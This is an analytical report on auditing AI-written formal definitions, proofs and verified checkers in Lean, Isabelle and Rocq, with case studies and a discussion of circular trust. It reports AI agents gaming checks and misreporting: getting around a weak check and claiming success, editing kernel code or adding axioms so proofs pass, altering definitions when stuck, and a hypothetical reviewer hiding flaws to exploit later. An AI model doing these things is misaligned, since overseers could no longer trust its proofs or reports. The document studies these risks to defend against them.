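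People take shortcuts too. Hales replaced the usual definition of density with a statement about spheres in a finite container because it was easier to formalise. But he said so, and other mathematicians could check that the usual statement followed.

It is unclear whether AI systems make more errors per statement than people do. The rates of 18% to 42% can't fairly be compared with the two specification errors in nine years. The rates are the share of statements that an AI judge rejected soon after an agent wrote them, while the two errors are the ones that experts happened to find in a mature library. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would have people and AI systems formalise the same material and give both versions to reviewers who didn't know which was which.

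The difference in volume between AI systems and people is much clearer. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing some 14 million lines of Lean. At the rates the seL4 and CompCert teams achieved, that would take about 800 to 1,400 person-years. Even if AI systems made fewer errors per definition than people do, they could still add errors to a library faster than anyone could find them.

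Most of those lines are presumably proofs, which nobody needs to read. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the statements made up only about 0.3% of the code. But Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 new definitions in the statement files, supporting 38 theorems. One file defines its own versions of Turing machines and of NP, a standard class of computational problems.

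Another file states a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about algebras built from infinite groups. The file is only 223 lines long but contains 22 new definitions. One of them covers only objects in the same universe as the group. This may well be harmless, but only someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean can tell, and OpenAI's records describe the code as reviewed by agents. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the construction lacked a property the conjecture requires, and mathematicians were still arguing about it four weeks later. The formal statement includes that property and, according to Kallel and El Louadi, defines it in the standard way. If the other definitions are also right and the checkers are sound, the proof already rules out this objection, so settling the dispute depends largely on people being able to judge the definitions.

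### If the error is deliberate

People often find accidental errors without looking for them. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public collection. The proof was surprisingly easy because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until the proof appeared.

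Someone who plants an error would try to avoid leaving such a clue. Suppose a library defines "sends data" to cover every ordinary network connection but leaves out one obscure channel. Programs that send data over those connections fail the check, and programs that send nothing pass. All the expected theorems about network connections are provable, and no hypothesis is contradictory. But a program that leaks passwords through the obscure channel also passes. An attacker could put this gap several definitions below the one a reviewer reads.

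Random sampling gives a reasonable estimate of accidental errors but is a poor defence against planted ones. If an attacker plants one bad definition among 10,000, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it, and may still not recognise it. Reading every definition that an important statement uses is much safer, because a bad definition elsewhere cannot change that statement's meaning. AI reviewers are also less useful against planted errors than against accidental ones if the system that planted the error, or a copy of it, does the reviewing.

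None of the audits reports an error that an AI system planted on purpose, and none was designed to look for one. But training can produce similar errors without any intent to deceive. If developers reward a system for proofs that pass, and let it write its own definitions, training favours definitions that make the proofs easier and get past the existing checks. In the discussion Rute started, a participant called GasStationManager worried that a model might learn to "prove" that its code does one thing while the code does another. The risk to people who rely on that proof would be the same whether the model had planned this or had only learned what earned a reward.

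## Auditing AI-written definitions in a shared library

AI systems write so much code that reading every definition behind an important statement can seem hopeless. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had used the company's model Sol to formalise a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write, so Sol worked about 80 times as fast. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps to maintain mathlib, gives these line counts and times in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

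### Which lines people have to read

Most of the 1.2 million lines don't need to be read by a person, because they are either proofs, which the kernel checks, or definitions that appear only in proofs. People have to read the statement, every definition it uses, the definitions those depend on, and so on until they reach definitions they already trust.

An audit can take very little work. In July 2026, a colleague sent Buzzard a 1,076-line Lean file with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. One AI model, Sol, had found the counterexample, and another, Fable, had formalised it. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it matched his colleague's description, and that the proof compiled.

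People may later need to read code that nobody needs to read today. Sol's code includes hard theorems of global class field theory, a part of number theory that Buzzard had thought far out of reach for formalisation in 2025. People working on other projects will want to use those theorems, and will then have to read the definitions behind them.

### An audit in eight steps

After an AI system called Gauss produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggested extracting the main theorem and its definitions into a separate project without the proofs. A person would read this short version, and programs would then recheck the full project and compare it with the short version. The procedure below adds tests, a search for counterexamples, an AI review and a record of approvals.

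| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write or approve the target statement and freeze it | Later changes to the target | Mistakes already in the target |
| 2. List every definition the statement depends on | Definitions several levels down | Whether any of them is right |
| 3. Check the axioms and compare the submission with the frozen statement | Unfinished proofs, extra axioms, altered definitions | Mistakes that both versions contain |
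| 4. Read each definition | Missing cases, misleading names | Unfamiliar conventions, well-hidden gaps |
| 5. Test each definition | Wrong results in the tested cases | Untested cases, and misunderstandings that the tests share |
| 6. Search for counterexamples | Statements that are false as written | Statements that are true but too weak |
| 7. Ask a different AI model for a review | Some errors that people overlook | Errors that both models make or conceal |
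| 8. Record who approved what, and recheck after changes | Later edits to approved definitions | Anything the other steps missed |

If the auditor has to correct a definition at any point, the audit starts again with a new frozen statement.

### Freezing the statement and comparing the proof with it

Ideally, a person writes the statement in a clean copy of Lean, using only definitions that people already trust. If the statement needs an AI-written definition, the auditor copies it into the frozen file so that nobody can change it unnoticed. When listing the definitions that this one depends on, the auditor can stop at those that many people use and have proved many theorems about. In 2025, Rute wished for a tool to produce the whole list automatically.

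Lean's developers wrote the comparator tool for step 3, originally to judge AI-written proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the auditor supplies a list of permitted axioms and a challenge file that states the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Comparator rechecks the proof, confirms that it uses only the permitted axioms, and confirms that everything the statement uses is identical in the challenge and the submission.

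The auditor must not compile the submission beforehand, because a malicious submission could alter the challenge file. In December 2025, Rute wrote in the Lean community's chat that such attacks were probably beyond current AI systems. That assumption is no longer safe, because people using AI found a series of soundness bugs in Lean the following summer. Buzzard compiled the Grothendieck file on his own laptop after scanning it for dangerous commands, which was reasonable for a short file from a colleague. But nobody can scan a million lines that way, and he ran Sol's project in isolation.

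The auditor must also trust everything the challenge file imports, which is a serious limitation for a shared library. If the library contains a wrong definition, the challenge and the submission both use it, and comparator still reports a match.

Comparator gives even less protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to `Answer`, and is meant to define `Answer` as either true or false. The solver can instead define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The instructions on Reservoir therefore require a further check, possibly by a person, of every definition a solver supplies.

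SafeVerify, an older tool by GasStationManager, makes a similar comparison between two compiled files but doesn't isolate the build. As Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes, the tool normally rejects any change to a finished definition, but it treats a definition as unfinished if it relies on one that the auditor left open. For example, an auditor might define `Safe` as "the output is below `limit`" and leave `limit` for the solver to choose. SafeVerify would then also let the solver rewrite `Safe`, perhaps so that every program satisfies it. SafeVerify doesn't recheck imported files either, so Rute suggests also running lean4checker on the whole project.

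### Reading and testing each definition

A reader should begin with what the statement assumes, because comparing a proof with the frozen statement won't reveal an assumption already in that statement. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that it had formalised the entire paper behind the Erdős counterexample. Buzzard and a colleague found that the code assumed a deep theorem of number theory and derived the counterexample from it. This was faithful to the paper, but the theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and nobody had formalised it yet. Removing that assumption took Sol's 1.2 million lines.

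Readers also need to know the library's conventions. Buzzard has argued that mathlib should become the standard source for every mathematical definition in use. In *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, Chow (2025) worried that this could force awkward quirks of Lean on mathematicians. In the same discussion, James Hanson pointed out that mathlib has two versions of the dual of a Banach space, which specialists think of as one object with several topologies. A specialist who doesn't know Lean could easily misread a statement that mentions either version.

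Tests find mistakes that readers miss. Suppose an AI system writes this definition of a leap year:

`def IsLeap (y : ℕ) : Prop := 4 ∣ y ∧ ¬ 100 ∣ y`

Under this definition, a leap year is any year divisible by 4 but not by 100. The AI system has forgotten that years divisible by 400 are leap years too. An auditor can test the definition in three ways:

- Examples and non-examples: 2024 should be a leap year, while 1900 and 2023 should not. The definition passes all these tests, and only an auditor who thinks of trying 2000 will find the mistake.
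- Expected theorems: any 400 consecutive years should include 97 leap years. Under this definition they include only 96, so the theorem is impossible to prove.
- A separate definition: someone who hasn't seen the first version writes their own, and an AI system tries to prove that the two are equivalent.

The separate definition might look like this:

`def IsLeap' (y : ℕ) : Prop := (4 ∣ y ∧ ¬ 100 ∣ y) ∨ 400 ∣ y`

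The proof of equivalence fails because the definitions give different results for the year 400. But if two people both forget the 400-year leap-year rule, their definitions will be provably equivalent even though both are wrong.

Rute recommends following the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project whose contributors proved test theorems that only the intended definition could satisfy. AI systems can write the proofs, since the kernel checks them, but a person has to choose which theorems the definition should satisfy. Known results can also serve as tests. In February 2026, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, also contained 588 statements of solved problems, partly because a solved variant is a good test of an open one.

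A proof that an AI-written definition is equivalent to a human-written one also lets the auditor put the human-written definition in the frozen statement and use the equivalence to transfer the theorem to it. Nobody then has to trust the AI-written definition, even if the whole proof uses it.

A library should still use only one of the two definitions and keep the other with the tests. Oliver Nash, another participant in Chow's discussion, pointed out that a lemma with five assumptions, each with two versions, would have 32 variants.

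### Counterexamples and AI reviewers

Buzzard's experience shows why counterexamples are worth looking for. He asked Fable and ChatGPT to write an explanation of some theory he needed for his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and when he read it he missed a false claim. The company Logos gave the text to its AI tool, which produced an explicit counterexample. Buzzard found this much more convincing than a comment that an argument was hard to follow, because he could check it himself.

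This kind of search can only expose a false statement, and a statement may be true even if a definition it relies on is too lenient. The auditor should therefore also look for unwanted objects that satisfy the definition, such as an insecure program that counts as secure.

Reviews by AI models are cheap but hard to rely on. In the benchmark audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, one model found 87% of the known errors. A second model trained on similar text would probably overlook many of the same errors. If it were equally good and its mistakes were independent, the two together would miss fewer than 2%, but nobody appears to have measured how much a second model adds in an audit like this. A review by either model is more useful if the auditor asks for a specific object that the definition classifies wrongly, because a person can check the answer.

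### Keeping a record

An approval applies only to the exact version that somebody read. To track versions, LeanEval, a set of Lean problems for testing provers, for example, puts only the solver's own files into a clean copy of the problem and records the source revision and a digest, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. A definition's digest must also cover every definition it depends on, because an edit to any of them can change its meaning without changing its text. When the digest changes, someone has to recheck every approved statement that depends on the edited definition.

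Recording which parts AI wrote is harder. Some Lean projects list AI systems as co-authors of individual changes, and Claude can add its own name automatically. In the Lean community's chat, Alex Kontorovich asked whether code is still his own if he looks up theorem names and syntax with Claude and pastes in parts of its answers. Because it is much easier to establish who approved each definition, the record should always include those people's names.

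### How long an audit takes

OpenAI's formal statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long and contains 22 new definitions. Suppose a statement of that size belongs to a development as large as Sol's, and everything else it uses is in mathlib. The times below are assumptions for definitions of moderate difficulty:

| Task | Hours per definition | Hours for 22 definitions |
|---|---|---|
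| Reading by one person | 0.5 | 11 |
| Reading by a second person | 0.5 | 11 |
| Choosing and running tests | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 2 | 44 |

The audit takes a little more than one person's working week. The auditors read about one line in 5,400. Reading all 1.2 million lines at the same pace would take one person 60,000 hours, or about 30 person-years.

The audit time depends strongly on how many other unapproved definitions the 22 rely on. If each of the 22 used three others, and each of those used three more, the auditors would have to examine 286 definitions, which would take 572 hours, or about 14 working weeks. At the other extreme, Rute found that the statement Gauss proved used a single definition from outside mathlib, which would take two hours to audit. Approved definitions also save time later, because the next theorem can use them without another audit.

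### Mathlib's rules

Mathlib's maintainers already treat definitions more cautiously than proofs. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, contributors can mark a small change as "easy" to get quick approval, but generally not if it adds or changes a definition. Anyone may review a proposed change, but only a maintainer can give final approval. The reviewers are volunteers, and in September 2025 they had almost 2,000 proposed changes waiting.

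Mathlib's maintainers allow AI-written code, but contributors must state which tools they used and how, understand all of the code, and vouch for it. According to the guidelines, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of mathlib's standards, which cover generality and ease of maintenance as well as correctness. These rules help reviewers, but they depend on contributors being honest about their use of AI, and they wouldn't stop someone from submitting a planted error under their own name.

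### The argument over "sloplib"

In *sloplib*, Buzzard (February 2026) asked, as a thought experiment, what would go wrong if AI systems built and maintained their own extended copy of mathlib, however ugly the code. AI systems cannot work in Lean on many of the biggest research problems because nobody has written the definitions needed to state them. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 definitions were missing and thought such a library might supply them in months instead of years.

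thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* quotes rules that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted for merely-true, an AI library they never launched. The library would accept, without human review, any Lean file that compiled without unfinished proofs or added axioms. Contributors could edit or delete each other's work, and every Lean update would remove the files that no longer compiled. These rules would work well enough for proofs but are risky for definitions, because a contributor could change the meaning of someone else's theorem by editing a definition, without causing an error.

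Terence Tao argued that such a library already existed in some sense. The Equational Theories Project settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another, mostly with computer-generated proofs that give people no insight. The project is a favourable case for auditing because its questions all have the same form. Anyone who has checked how it represents a law and an implication can understand the statements of millions of results.

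Most research needs many more definitions than that, and the participants disagreed about how hard they would be to check. Buzzard first thought checking them would not take much time. Chris Henson, who mostly works on computer science, replied that he spends significant effort on any definition he knows AI helped to write. Michael Rothgang added that finding the right definitions is the hardest part of formalising differential geometry.

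Buzzard then tried the example of connected reductive groups, which appear throughout modern number theory. He asked an expert, Brian Conrad, who warned that one plausible definition fails for some number systems. A cheap version of Claude produced a definition that left out the condition that makes a group reductive. Buzzard concluded that AI was not ready to write such definitions, and feared that reviewing its attempts would take longer than writing the definition himself. He also recalled that people had needed three attempts to define a scheme correctly.

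Newer models may well do better on such definitions. But Chow also mentions Buzzard's point that people can never completely automate writing definitions. Even if a better model wrote fewer wrong definitions, somebody would still have to judge the definitions it wrote.

According to Kontorovich, Christian Szegedy thinks mathematics is self-correcting, because an AI system that runs into trouble with a wrong definition will repair it, as people do. This is plausible for a definition that many theorems use.

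Shreyas Srinivas asked GPT-5.2 to formalise a famous theorem about networks of computers. When it got stuck on a proof, it added very strong assumptions to its lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. An AI system that is stuck on a proof may change a definition instead of fixing the proof, and if the proof then succeeds, nothing prompts the system to check the definition again.

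### Treating new definitions like axioms

Martin Dvořák made the strictest proposal in the debate, which was that an AI library should contain only theorems about mathlib's existing definitions and add no public definitions. Nobody would then have to check new definitions, and Buzzard's five-minute check would be enough for many results. Jireh Loreaux objected that such a library could not get very far. He is right, especially about applications. Tyler Josephson, whose group was preparing a large AI formalisation of science, expected to need many definitions that mathlib doesn't have, in fields whose literature is less precise than mathematics.

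A milder rule would be to treat new definitions with the suspicion people already give to axioms. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A new definition is less dangerous, because it cannot make a false statement provable if the kernel is sound. Auditors therefore need to know every axiom the proof uses, but only the definitions the statement uses.

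A rule could let AI systems freely propose definitions and use them in proofs, but require a named person to approve a definition before it appears in the statement of a published theorem. Lean would list any unapproved definitions, as it now lists axioms. For an author, this would be little more trouble than declaring an axiom is today.

The review would be feasible for mathematics. At two hours each, Buzzard's 1,000 missing definitions would take 2,000 hours, or about one person-year. If 100 of them were as awkward as reductive groups and took two weeks each, the total would rise to about five person-years, less than a quarter of the effort that went into seL4. Finding reviewers would be harder than funding them, because each of those 100 definitions needs someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

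## Verifiers and verified systems that AI has built

An auditor who reads AI-written definitions can still rely on a proof assistant that people built. In a project that Philipp described in November 2026, AI agents wrote the verifier too. They produced checkers for the answers of SAT solvers, answer-set solvers, and SMT solvers such as z3, which handle arithmetic and functions as well as Boolean logic. People use answer-set solvers to show, for example, that no attack on a security protocol exists within a given number of steps.

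The agents, most of them running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an earlier project that gave reason to be suspicious of AI agents. The agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own automatic verifier. Some faults survived the proofs, such as an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that worked for only one set of parameters. One agent got around a weak check and reported success.

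### How the agents built a checker

The agents followed the same procedure for nearly every certificate format:

1. An agent writes a specification in Isabelle, which defines what the solver's input means and which steps a certificate may contain.
2. Other agents search for counterexamples, and Philipp judges whether the specification says what he meant. A tool then blocks the agents that work from the specification from editing it. They can report that it is unworkable, with evidence, but they can't change it.
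3. Agents prove in Isabelle that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. Isabelle generates a reference checker from the definitions.
4. Separate agents write a faster checker in Rust. They prove it correct with Verus, using a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions as the specification.
5. Another agent reruns all the proofs and tests from a clean copy. An agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.
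6. A list names everything that people still have to trust, with a reason for each entry. A tool compares the list with the code and stops if it finds an assumption that isn't listed.

The second checker exists partly for speed, and on the largest answer-set proof it was 30 to 45 times faster than the reference checker. It also exposes mistakes, because any disagreement between the two needs an explanation. In one series of tests, the two LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 cases, including about 3,200 that both had to reject, although the tests revealed six differences in how they read input files. The two are not fully independent, because the agents who wrote the Rust version read the Isabelle version first. Nobody has proved that the copied definitions in step 4 match the originals.

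z3 produced no suitable certificates, so the agents modified it. Suppose z3 receives three statements: a = b, p(a) is true, and p(b) is false. A SAT checker would treat these as three unrelated unknowns and see no contradiction. The certificate adds the missing step, which is that if a = b, then p(a) and p(b) are both true or both false. The checker confirms this step with a rule about equality and handles the rest like a hinted SAT proof. Other rules cover arithmetic and statements about all numbers. If z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one.

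### Checking the answers behind the checkers

Verus had verified the Rust checkers, but Verus relies on z3, the solver that Philipp had set out not to trust. He therefore collected every query that Verus sent to z3 for 20 program packages, including the three Rust checkers, and used the new checkers to check z3's certificates.

They certified all 3,726 queries. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate Isabelle-based checker accepted the other 16, which involve binary numbers of fixed length. The fast checker was therefore never the only check on its own correctness proof, because the reference checker doesn't use Verus.

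A certificate shows that a query is contradictory, but not that the query means what the programmer wrote. The agents therefore formalised the last stage of Verus's translation in Isabelle and built a tool that recomputes each query and compares it with the one z3 received. All 3,726 queries matched. The earlier stages, which start from the Rust code, still have to be right. Philipp knows of three bugs in those stages that let Verus accept a false claim. Two involve a type whose own definition leads to a contradiction, the danger that makes inductive types hard for kernel authors.

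The 100% success rate is limited evidence because all 20 packages were Philipp's own. The three checkers account for 3,533 of the queries, about 95%. The rest came from 17 small examples, nine from his tutorial and eight that an agent wrote to try out Verus's features. He accepts that the result shows only that the certificates cover the code he designed them for. On Verus's standard library, a slightly harder test, the checkers certified 95.9% of the queries and left 87 to z3.

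The bugs the project found in other people's software are stronger evidence that the checkers are useful. Tests against these checkers and other independent programs exposed soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers. Philipp reported most of them on 18 November, and within three days the maintainers of the answer-set solver clasp fixed both bugs he sent them.

A bug in Sundance, a new SMT solver, shows a limit of certificates. Philipp's test file adds the assumption x = 1, withdraws it, adds x = 2, and has the solver check for a contradiction. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. The verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, but it was for a different problem. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original input itself, which is why Philipp's parsers are part of the trusted base.

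### What the agents' own tests missed

The specification for the last stage of Verus's translation failed four of its six reviews, even though the agents' validation tool had reported full success. The reviewers found unjustified axioms and a mistake with bound variables, which people also often get wrong. The false query in the fourth round got through because two programs split the same name differently. Philipp's agents have since compared the two programs on two million altered inputs and found no disagreement.

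The parser whose tests missed 15 of 18 planted faults reads queries about binary and floating-point numbers. Three of the 15 missed faults were dangerous, and one of those confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then wrote 101 more tests, which catch all 18 faults, but they knew what the faults were, so this is little evidence that the tests would catch other faults.

Proofs also failed to catch some changes that mattered. A program made 492 small changes to verified code, and Verus rejected 396 of them. Most of the other 96 were harmless. For example, 32 only made a checker reject more proofs. But five affected how a verified program reported its verdict, which the specification did not cover at the time.

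Philipp also planted faults to test whether the project's safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that enforce the project's rules, such as the ban on editing reviewed specifications, had gaps in six places. After repairs, the same faults no longer got through, though new ones might. These tools are ordinary agent-written code that runs under the agents' own user account, so they might not stop an agent that set out to disable them. One agent in these tests reported that it had created nothing, although it had changed the code that prints the verdict.

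### The xv6 operating system proof

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they and a group of Claude agents verified its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof takes up about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote nearly 1.27 million of these, and other tools generated the rest.

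The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers several user programs. If someone types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds with eight processor cores running at once and even if the power fails at any moment. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, and it doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. seL4's developers did prove that their system prevents such leaks.

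The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's two main proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair to seL4's developers, who had to build many of their own tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had been publishing verified file systems since 2015, and they started with Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and a detailed model of RISC-V processors written in the language Sail. But their proof also covers concurrency and hardware behaviour that seL4's developers left out or assumed. AI clearly saved a lot of labour, but comparing the two projects doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

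The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and most only told an agent which proof to finish. The long ones were about design. Agents proved theorems well once they had a clear specification, but they were bad at inventing abstractions and at working out which part of a concurrent program controls which data.

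In the file system, for instance, agents described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became too long to work with. The researchers made them define files and directories first, and the agents could then finish the proofs. On other tasks, agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers discarded the work and started again with more precise instructions, and the hardest three tasks took three attempts each. They admit that they hadn't fully understood these problems themselves, so the failures weren't entirely due to the agents.

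The function that allocates the record for a new file could not be proved correct because of a bug in the xv6 kernel, which could make a record available for reuse before the kernel had finished with it. One agent changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, which the researchers noticed because the agent couldn't upload its change to the official xv6 code. Another attempt added an axiom, which they noticed because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem uses. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

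Another mistake, which a list of axioms could not have exposed, was in the theorem about power failures. The theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk, so it guaranteed nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

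To check what the theorem about user programs means, people have to read 4,627 lines of the project's definitions, in addition to the RISC-V model and standard libraries. Agents wrote these definitions too, including models of the memory and the disk. If the models are wrong, the theorem doesn't apply to real machines, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared them with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. The 77 tests exposed 35 discrepancies. For example, the disk model handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. Correcting the model meant revising part of the driver's proof. Purely mathematical definitions can't be checked this way, because there is no real machine to test them against.

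AI also made the proof much easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 moves addresses throughout the compiled program and breaks proofs that mention them. Agents updated the proofs 26 times. A typical update took 35 minutes, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Later, an agent translated the whole project into Lean with some supervision. A false proof would now have to pass two unrelated proof-checking kernels. But the agent also translated the definitions, and the bug in the tool for the RISC-V model shows that translation can change a definition's meaning.

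### From a program to a chip design

Hickey (2026) reports in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that he directed AI agents to build everything from application software to a processor design in five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote a compiler, a small program that runs several tasks at once, and a RISC-V processor. He submitted the processor design to a shared manufacturing run in August 2026. The agents also formalised a large body of number theory. The account is Hickey's own, and he is a specialist who helped build the MetaPRL proof assistant.

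The strength of the verification varies by stage. Lean's kernel checked the proofs about the compiler and about the code that generates some of the circuits. At later stages, Yosys, a SAT-based tool, compared different descriptions of the circuit, because no general tool can import Verilog, the language of the chip design, into Lean. An LRAT proof for each answer could remove the need to trust the SAT solver, but the translation from Verilog into clauses would still have to be trusted.

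Lean-checked code generated only a minority of the processor. In the August design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, came from circuits that this code had generated. The other 614 came from Verilog that agents wrote directly. Hickey later submitted a larger revision, in which the generated circuits make up 12.9% of the logic cells. No chip exists yet, and delivery is due in May 2027.

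Hickey began each task by writing the goal in ordinary language. Agents looked for gaps and contradictions and then interviewed him, and he set the criteria for success before the work started. He held 20 recorded meetings to decide on designs, and took irreversible steps, such as purchases and submissions, himself. He writes that he worked evenings and weekends, but his records show about 37 hours of involvement in the last five days, close to a full-time job.

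He also has agents restate each specification in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the new version. This works well if the simpler version is enough for the reader, because everything it states follows from what the agents proved. A wrong definition in the simpler version would still mislead the reader.

Some of his claims are too strong. He says no incorrect proof can have entered the project's records because Lean's kernel checked every proof, but Lean's developers were still fixing soundness bugs ten days after the work he counts ended on 11 August. He probably didn't trigger such a bug by accident, and anyone can recheck the public proofs with a repaired kernel. He also argues that verification now makes people more productive instead of slowing them down. It is plausible that one person could direct this much work only because nobody had to read the proofs, but he has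 no reliable figure for the cost. He withdrew his only estimate on the day he made it, after a second measurement differed by a factor of 52.

### What AI has taken over

| Project | What people still did | Human-built tools it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Solver checkers (Philipp) | Chose what to build; judged the specifications | Isabelle, Verus, compilers for Rust and ML; z3 and the answer-set solver clingo, which agents modified |
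| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Chose the theorems; designed the layers of the proof; restarted agents that got stuck; caught an added axiom | Rocq, Iris, the RISC-V model, an emulator, xv6 itself |
| Application to silicon (Hickey) | Wrote the goals; decided on designs; submitted the chip | Lean, mathlib, Yosys and other chip-design software |

AI now writes the proofs, does most of the programming and makes the routine repairs after each change. In all three projects, people accepted proofs they had never read, which is reasonable when a sound kernel has checked them. AI also wrote the first versions of most specifications and found many of the mistakes in them.

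It is less certain whether AI can do the design without human help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply the main abstractions, while Philipp's agents wrote all the specifications themselves. But Philipp's project had earlier certificate formats to build on, including one he had helped design, so it may have been the easier task. Newer models may also do better.

None of the projects shows that AI can replace the person who judges whether a specification matches what people want. Agents' tests passed even though a specification allowed false claims, and the first theorem about power failures in xv6 didn't cover files that users had saved. Other agents caught some such errors, but a person still had to decide what counted as an error. The material Philipp had to review is about as long as seL4's specification. At the review rates in the budget for a hand-built verifier, two careful reviewers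 would need 0.3 to 1.3 person-years to review it, however quickly AI wrote the rest.

Each of these projects relied on a proof assistant that people had developed over many years. AI has written complete kernels for Lean, but people had already defined Lean's logic and written other kernels to compare the AI's kernels with. Nobody has yet shown that AI can build a trustworthy proof checker for a new logic without a human-built checker to test it against.

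## How much circular dependence is tolerable

Philipp's agents wrote a verifier and reviewed each other's work, but they proved the verifier correct in a proof assistant that people had built. The safety of such an arrangement depends less on how much of it AI wrote than on what people must accept without further checking. The dependence is circular if the reasons for trusting the verifier lead back to the AI system whose claims people wanted to check, or to a similar one.

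| Arrangement | Where trust ends | Is there a loop? | What could pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes proofs for a human-built kernel | The kernel and the statement | No | A proof that exploits a kernel bug, or proves the wrong statement |
| AI reviews a human-built checker | The people who wrote and read the checker | Only if people rely on a clean review | Flaws the reviewer missed or kept back |
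| AI writes a checker, and a human-built kernel checks a proof that it is correct | The kernel and the correctness theorem | No, unless the AI exploits a kernel bug | Behaviour the theorem doesn't mention |
| AI writes both the checker and its specification | Whoever judged the specification | Yes, if no person did | A checker that correctly follows a bad specification |
| AI writes a checker that only AI vouches for | The AI | Yes | Anything |

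### Loops that form over time

AI-written proofs create no circular dependence when a human-built kernel checks them. An AI-written checker is nearly as safe if such a kernel has checked the proof that the checker is correct and a person has read the theorem being proved.

A loop can still form later. Suppose people use a human-built kernel to verify an AI-written checker, retire the kernel because the new checker is faster, and later use that checker to verify its AI-written successor. Each step looks reasonable, but after a few rounds the only human-built part of the chain is a program nobody runs any more. The remedy is to keep the original kernel and every correctness proof, so that anyone can recheck the chain from the beginning. Milawa's users can do this by going back to the simple checker at the bottom of its chain.

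### A reviewer that keeps flaws back

An AI system that reviews a human-built checker could report most of the flaws it finds and withhold a few to exploit later. Each confirmed report would make people trust the system more, so it would have an incentive to report many flaws.

Comparing two reviewers' reports doesn't reveal flaws that both conceal. Suppose one reports 20 flaws, the other reports 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's flaws, so its 15 reports are probably about 60% of the total, which puts the total at 25. The lists contain 23 different flaws, so about two remain to be found. If both reviewers know of three more flaws and conceal them, the estimate is still 25. Planted faults have a similar weakness, because they test whether a reviewer can find a flaw but not whether it would report one that is useful to it.

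Reviewers also miss problems they aren't trying to hide. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) cites a report by Juliet Meza on attacks that get false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. According to the report's title, AI proof reviewers mostly miss these attacks.

A flaw that the reviewer conceals is dangerous mainly if the reviewer, or a copy of it, later submits proofs to the same checker. The reviewer should therefore come from a different developer than the prover. This makes the two less likely to share what they know, but can't rule it out.

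### When AI writes both sides, or vouches for itself

A proof that a program meets its specification shows little if the same misunderstanding shaped both. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that such a proof has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently. They pointed out that in practice programmers change one after seeing the other fail, so the two are no longer independent.

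Their objection applies well to AI agents. Suppose an agent writes a specification that wrongly treats numbers with a leading zero as octal, writes a parser with the same mistake, and proves that the two agree. The proof is valid, but the parser still misreads those numbers. A person who reads the specification can break this circular dependence, as Philipp did for most of his project. A small circular dependence remains in the parsers whose specifications no human read.

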